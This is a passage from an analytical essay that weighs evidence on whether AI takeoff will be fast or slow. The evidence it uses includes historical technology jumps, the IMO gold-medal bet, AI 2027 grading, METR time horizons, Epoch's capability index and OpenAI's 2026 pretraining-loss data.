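| First transatlantic telegraph | Over 2,000 years ahead for a message of 140 characters | Slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words |
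| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years ahead in energy for a given weight | No clear gain in explosive power for a given cost |

Some of the survey's patterns support Christiano. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These trends averaged two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for the other trends. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but its payload was small and it could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Jumps are easier where nobody has been trying hard to improve that feature, as Christiano's argument about investment implies.

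Other patterns support Yudkowsky's view. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Similarly, AI might improve steadily at each part of research for years but have little effect on the pace of progress until it can do the last essential part. The pace would then increase suddenly.

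In the survey, fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, it matters more for takeoff than the number of jumps does, because a fast takeoff is above all a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

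Only two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI. Neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress, although AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, had a reputation as a breakthrough. The image recognition data covered just two years before AlexNet. Go was not in the sample, but by Christiano's final estimate, AlphaGo's successor would have been on the borderline of the survey's smallest category of jump.

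### From one field to research in general

Go is unusually well suited to sudden advances. The rules are exact, each game has a clear winner, and a program can cheaply play millions of games against itself. Christiano agreed that if AI improved AI the way DeepMind's systems improved at Go, takeoff would be extremely fast. But much of AI research lacks Go's advantages, because experiments are slow and expensive and researchers often disagree about what a result means.

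Research also combines many kinds of work, so a jump in one kind speeds up the whole only until another becomes the bottleneck. But a jump in the last kind of work that still needs people could have a very large effect, as extra range did for aeroplanes. Jumps in Go or protein structure prediction don't show whether AI research has such a final bottleneck, or how suddenly AI would overcome it.

Finally, AI might have jumped ahead in any of thousands of narrow fields, and people remember the few where it did. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should still expect a handful of jumps like AlphaGo. The likelihood ratio for these jumps is therefore close to one, and a reasonable estimate is between 1 and 1.2 in favour of fast takeoff, because a world without any would have fitted Christiano's view slightly better. The survey is about as weak as evidence against a fast takeoff that depends on a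 single discovery, since large jumps are uncommon in measures that many people are trying to improve. It is almost no evidence against a fast takeoff that depends on the research loop.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky used it to put numbers on a disagreement. Christiano set out the terms of their bet a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

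Yudkowsky had given a probability of at least 16 percent to an AI winning the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could earn a gold medal. When he learned that the rules required developers to release the AI openly before the contest, he restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, then gave 8 percent to an AI winning gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, provided it existed before the contest and worked within the challenge's time limits. He gave 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, which was usually problem six under his definition.

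In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42. According to the company's announcement, reproduced by Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, without tools or internet access.

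The results met the terms of the bet, except that neither company had released its model, a requirement Yudkowsky had explicitly set aside. The two men had been inconsistent about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. In a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required an AI built before the contest. The companies announced their scores within days of the contest, so the results satisfied both readings. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Both models failed on problem six, so his 4 percent forecast about the hardest problem held up.

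If we take the forecasts as exactly 16 and 8 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, which is about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. The gold medal was stronger evidence than its absence would have been because both men thought it unlikely, though Yudkowsky less so.

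When two people's forecasts differ by a factor of 2, it doesn't follow that their theories of takeoff differ by the same factor. Christiano said he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated theorem proving, and little about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

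Even so, he expected a gold medal to change his mind substantially. It might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors set the pace more than the steady growth of AI models does. That would move the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The medal might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, a ratio of 2. He therefore expected it to be about as informative about the speed of takeoff as about when transformative AI would arrive.

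The gold medal deserves less weight as evidence about speed for several reasons. Christiano had said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems, and this is what happened. Epoch AI notes that AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal. OpenAI also credited general-purpose methods rather than anything built for the contest, which is closer to the steady improvement of general models than to the engineering breakthrough Christiano had in mind.

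The result also depended on luck, since a different set of problems could have reversed it without any change in the AI. Christiano had worried that an AI would get four attempts at a gold medal, and that in an easy year it might need to solve few hard problems to win one. Epoch AI judges that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

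Most important, many people who did not share Yudkowsky's view of takeoff would have taken his side of the bet. One commenter on Christiano's post said so, adding that his reasons were probably different. He believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16 percent. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy, because he had wanted Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. Someone who expected AI to improve quickly and then transform the economy over several years would have confidently predicted the gold medal. The bet was a severe test of Christiano's forecast, which failed, but a poor test of slow takeoff, because the same result was likely under a slow takeoff that began soon. The research problems in mathematics that AI has solved since are poor tests for the same reason.

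A fair estimate of the ratio between fast and slow takeoff is therefore between 1 and 1.5. It is above 1 because Christiano said before the event, reasoning from his own view, that a gold medal should count in favour of a hard takeoff.

The two men had looked for better bets. Yudkowsky proposed several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a training run costing $10 trillion, and, before the world ends, a four-year period in which world output doubles. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after people had dealt with the danger of AI acting against their intentions. He was willing to bet on growth, but they had still not solved the problem of how Yudkowsky could collect in time. Christiano also thought he gave a much higher probability than Yudkowsky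 did to training runs costing $1 billion, but they never recorded their probabilities, so the outcome cannot settle anything between them.

### The predictions in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains many more dated predictions. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The group checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that overall progress on the quantitative ones ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative ones, such as coding agents becoming useful while personal assistants struggled to find users, were on schedule.

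| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A curve from the group's forecasting model | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times on the curve first published, which contained an error |

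The total depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so the group averaged within each category first. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The group also graded its own predictions. It scored AI's effect on the speed of research as behind schedule mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of how large that effect was at the start.

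In an update later in 2026, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The increase is hard to interpret because the group had by then dropped its predictions about computing power in late 2025 and about benchmarks in mid-2025, where coding progress had been slower than it expected.

These grades mostly concern the date of takeoff, because the predictions cover the period before AI can automate AI research, and the main views expect much the same from that period. The group does conclude that if progress continues at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the year between full automation of coding and superintelligence would stretch to about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this estimate applies a slowdown measured in earlier progress to a stage that nobody has yet observed.

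The grades could become more informative with time. *AI 2027* describes accelerating progress, so real progress must also accelerate to stay at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. Under a slow takeoff or persistent bottlenecks, that fraction should fall as the scenario speeds up. It had not clearly fallen by the 2026 update, but the two grades are hard to compare because the list of predictions changed.

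Also, nobody who expects a slow takeoff has written an equally detailed scenario, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires probabilities from both sides. The nearest substitute is a survey in which forecasters predicted AI's progress during 2025. They made similar mistakes, expecting 88 percent on the coding benchmark by the end of the year when the best score was 81 percent, and underestimating the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. This suggests that the errors in *AI 2027* had little to do with its view of takeoff, and that the likelihood ratio from the grading is about one.

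### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked more directly about acceleration. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, whom it called experts, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent general forecasting records.

The survey used "effective compute", which combines hardware with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. At that rate, growth that used to take a year would take four months.

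The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought hardware was unlikely to speed up much, and that the most likely source of rapid gains was work on models after their initial training.

METR also asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain milestones. These changes help show what to look for, because each one implies a likelihood ratio. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8 to 18 percent, implying a ratio of about 2.5 in favour of a threefold acceleration. The experts' median would rise only from 20 to 20.5 percent, implying a ratio of about 1.03. These ratios are rough, because a group's median can hide very different changes among its members. Both groups would hardly change their estimates if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set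 of research tasks lasting about a day, because many already expected that by 2027.

The experts thought that if a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, a threefold acceleration was more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups differed even more over the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were above 18 percent for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Much of the disagreement about takeoff may therefore be about what fast AI progress would do to the world, and no measurement of AI research can resolve that part.

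The medians are only suggestive, because there were eighteen participants and some seem to have understood the questions differently. They are also opinions about takeoff, not observations. The question will provide evidence when it resolves, but a threefold acceleration would mainly be evidence against persistent bottlenecks, because slow takeoff also predicts that progress will speed up. Whether the acceleration stayed near threefold for years or kept growing within months would help distinguish slow from fast takeoff.

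Past jumps and recorded forecasts together probably favour fast takeoff by a factor of between 1 and 1.5. This estimate is a judgement based almost entirely on the Olympiad. A factor of 1.5 would raise a probability of 50 percent only to 60 percent. The factor is small because the forecasts with known outcomes are about when AI would reach particular abilities, and people with opposite views of takeoff could have made the same forecasts.

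## Trends in capability scores

The pace of progress over several years bears more directly on takeoff than the date of one achievement, which was the subject of the Olympiad bet, because a feedback loop in AI research should make AI improve faster and faster. The two best-known measures of that pace are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Both have risen faster since about 2024. To tell fast takeoff from slow, we need to know whether the pace increased once and then held steady or is still increasing.

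### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which relates the odds of success to the length of the task:

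odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model's odds are 4 to 1 (80 percent) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20 percent) on a sixteen-hour task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the model may finish the same task in minutes.

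In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. On this version, horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (3.6 times a year), but every 131 days since 2023 (6.9 times a year). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, estimates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute.

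The best models have since become hard to measure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers sixteen months of progress, so one result can't show whether the pace has changed in the past year.

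The interval is so wide because the test contains few tasks that the model fails. As METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of those, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks. The human times for these tasks are also the least reliable, since METR has more often guessed than measured them.

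Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A possible exception, still untested, is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend.

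In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

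### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and recent models score near 100 percent on the easy ones. ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* assigns each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, using this equation:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

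The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses, and α measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models were tested on the benchmarks used for each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 150. Some researchers also use ECI to calculate how much acceleration would sustain itself.

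The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among other models.

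Since that change, the best score has risen steadily, by about 15 points a year. It rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

### One change of pace, or continuing acceleration

A new training method can raise the pace of progress once, after which progress continues at a higher but constant rate. This pattern is compatible with fast takeoff, slow takeoff and persistent bottlenecks. A feedback loop would instead make progress keep accelerating, over years in a slow takeoff and eventually within months in a fast takeoff that depends on the loop.

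Steady and accelerating growth look alike at first. Suppose ECI is rising by 15 points a year. If the pace stays constant, the best score rises by 7.5 points in six months and 15 in a year. If the pace doubles over the course of each year, the score rises by about 9 points in six months and 21.6 in a year. The difference after six months is 1.5 points, while Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for a leading model extends about 3 points on either side. The difference would take about a year of data to stand out.

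Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to tell the patterns apart using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves. One was a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models, and a third allowed a single break at the date that best fit the data. The other five accelerated continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which represents an intelligence explosion that nothing slows down and becomes infinite on the date t₀.

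A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the study tested the curves on data not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the early observations, measured its error on the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also checked whether removing individual observations, or blocks of them, changed which curve performed best. The conclusions were the same whether they used only record-setting models, all the main releases of three large companies, or daily values.

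ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

This result fits a single change of pace only slightly better than a feedback loop. On each individual measure, several of the continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. The separate lines also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers chose their curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point. Someone choosing curves in early 2024 would have had no reason to include separate lines that changed at that point.

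Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 is an exception because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at its restricted conditions. A modest change could also have gone unnoticed, because only about a year of WeirdML V2 data predates reasoning models. But another measure supports Epoch AI's explanation. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Even GPT-5.5 managed only questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. If AI research in general had sped up, the horizon would probably have started growing faster too. It seems more likely that developers found a productive new method and put most of their effort into it.

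### Anthropic's internal index

The main evidence for a more recent acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, which includes models the company has not released. METR analysed AECI for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

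The estimate depends on the method, and other reasonable methods gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, as possible reasons for the gap.

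Much of the disagreement is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the same trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, and adds that the company probably also used more training compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic may just have been catching up after lagging on ECI. It also notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. A larger model can bring future progress forward without raising the pace afterwards.

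If the jump at Mythos were the only change, the points before and after it would lie on parallel lines. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could read the public models this way but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a combination fits quite well.

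| Reading of the Anthropic index | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| METR: change of slope in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Bot Mutiny on METR's version with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay: jump at Mythos, and a steeper slope from then on | 1.63 |
| dprkay: the same jump, with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The points are too few and too uncertain to choose between these readings, and dprkay thinks noise might explain the whole pattern. All of the readings have a steeper slope at the end, but none has a slope that increases repeatedly.

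Another explanation needs no feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, so the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

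Epoch AI's public scores show that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is less certain that reasoning training explains the change. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed, so this explanation requires that it scaled up reasoning training much later. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check its reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

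Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI caused the acceleration in capability scores and the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single change of slope is not evidence of compounding, whatever caused it.

### Why the vertical scale matters

A benchmark score can reliably show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Whether progress seems to accelerate therefore depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose an AI's odds of solving a typical problem triple every two months, starting at 1 to 243.

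| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 1:243 | 1:81 | 1:27 | 1:9 | 1:3 | 1:1 | 3:1 | 9:1 | 27:1 |
| Score | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

On a graph of percentage scores, the AI seems to make almost no progress for four months. Between months 6 and 12 it suddenly gains 65 points, then it seems to slow down. On a graph of log-odds, the same results form a straight line, so neither the sudden gain nor the slowdown reflects a change in the underlying pace.

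When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. If the first score was 1 percent and we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds of success rose about 234-fold, from 1:99 to about 2.4:1. Doubling the odds every month for eight months would multiply them by 256, which is enough to explain the change. On that path, the score would have been 14 percent in July and 39 percent in September, and two thirds of the total gain would have come in the last three months.

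Progress may still have been uneven, since two scores don't show how performance changed between them. The starting point is also uncertain. If the March score was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, the odds increased about 2,400 times instead of 234, although the difference between those starting scores would be invisible on a percentage graph. Log-odds also can't measure the size of the improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 percent, achieved with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, because the log-odds of 100 percent are infinite. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that AI improved very quickly at these puzzles in eight months, but not that the improvement accelerated.

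ECI and the time horizon are both based on log-odds. ECI counts a rise from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73 to 88 percent, and assumes that this holds for every benchmark. This is a convenient convention, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well. A steady rise in ECI corresponds roughly to a steady rise in the logarithm of the time horizon, which means exponential growth in hours, so a straight line on a graph of ECI and a steepening curve on a graph of hours can largely describe the same progress.

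Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. If Fithian is right, METR's graph exaggerates the progress made just before then and understates the acceleration since.

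The same growth in capability can appear as a hyperbola on one scale, an exponential curve on another, and a straight line on a third. A good fit to a hyperbola is therefore not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun, unless there is independent reason to think the scale's units represent equal amounts of ability.

### How independent the measures are

Epoch AI's three accelerating measures are closer to one observation than to three. They mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They may also share a distortion, because people who design benchmarks choose problems that distinguish between current models. AECI adds unreleased models from one company, but it uses the same method as ECI and similar tests.

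Models look less impressive in tests of ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between the tasks explain some of that gap, but it is large enough that a doubling in the pace of benchmark scores does not necessarily mean useful ability is improving twice as fast. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, is a partial check because it does not depend on anyone's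 choice of test problems.

Capability scores probably give a likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 for fast over slow takeoff, though this range is a judgement. The acceleration of 2024 came with a new training method, which is consistent with either hypothesis. The later acceleration at Anthropic looks like the moderate early speed-up that Christiano predicted, but a fast takeoff driven by AI speeding up AI research could easily go through the same stage. The scores are slightly stronger evidence against persistent bottlenecks, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, because that view predicts that the pace of progress will change little as AI takes over research. The factor would be larger if outsiders could rule out both a jump at Mythos and a late gain from reinforcement learning.

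## The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of thirteen of its models. A lower loss means that a model predicts unseen text better. OpenAI's loss had fallen slowly for three years, then began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. This acceleration is consistent with a feedback loop in AI research, but several ordinary causes could also have produced it.

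### What the loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, one looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". One does the same for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

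loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the two terms are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/4 would have the same loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists OpenAI's figures as 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If both are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40 percent to 47 percent.

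In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later methods mostly harness that intelligence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

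Loss also has a known relationship to compute, which Kaplan and several colleagues described in a 2020 paper on scaling laws. As the textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains, a graph of loss against compute is nearly a straight line over many orders of magnitude when both axes are logarithmic. Loss is therefore a power of compute:

loss = a × C^(−b)

C is the compute used in training, and a and b are constants. In the 2020 paper, ten times as much compute cut the loss by roughly a tenth. If the cut were exactly a tenth, three successive tenfold increases in compute would lower a loss of 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, which are reductions of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year should therefore see slightly smaller reductions each year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, the company would have to grow its compute faster or use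 it more efficiently.

### The break in OpenAI's data

OpenAI measured the loss of all thirteen models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about 4 and 10. The fit leaves out an unreleased model from November 2026, which had reached a loss of 0.732.

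The acceleration is about as large on a logarithmic scale, since the loss fell by about 2.5 percent a year before the break and by 18 percent a year after it. It also does not depend much on choosing the best date for the break, because the first line falls by about 0.07 in more than three years and the second by about 0.12 in nine months.

The slow part of the curve is less certain. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, which suggests that OpenAI trained them from nearly the same base model. If so, several of the thirteen points come from the same round of pretraining. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer uses longer tokens,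 which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the ratio of 7.1. The tokenizer change could not explain a fall in loss among models that share a tokenizer.

### Possible causes

**AI-driven research.** AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better training methods, but this probably explains only part of the break. If AI had doubled the pace of pretraining research, which is about the speed-up recently discussed for Anthropic as a whole, the loss would fall by 0.044 a year even if all earlier gains had come from research. That is less than a third of the new pace. Pachocki also seems to expect the main effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

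**More compute** is one possible explanation. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth, the fall since February would require about 23 times as much compute or an equivalent gain in efficiency. That is a large increase for nine months, but it would be less surprising if OpenAI had barely increased its pretraining runs for two years while continuing to buy hardware. OpenAI has not said how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show directly whether the newest models lie on the old curve.

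In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes a "null hypothesis" that the acceleration came from a backlog of ordinary research, without help from AI. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used its spare hardware for several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which would fit within the five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. gw is not certain that this is what happened, but thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

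The totals fit this account well. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year. By the same rule of thumb for compute, that rate requires compute and efficiency combined to grow about 4.5 times a year, which a company could achieve mostly by enlarging its training runs. The fall was abrupt because nearly all of it came at the end of the period.

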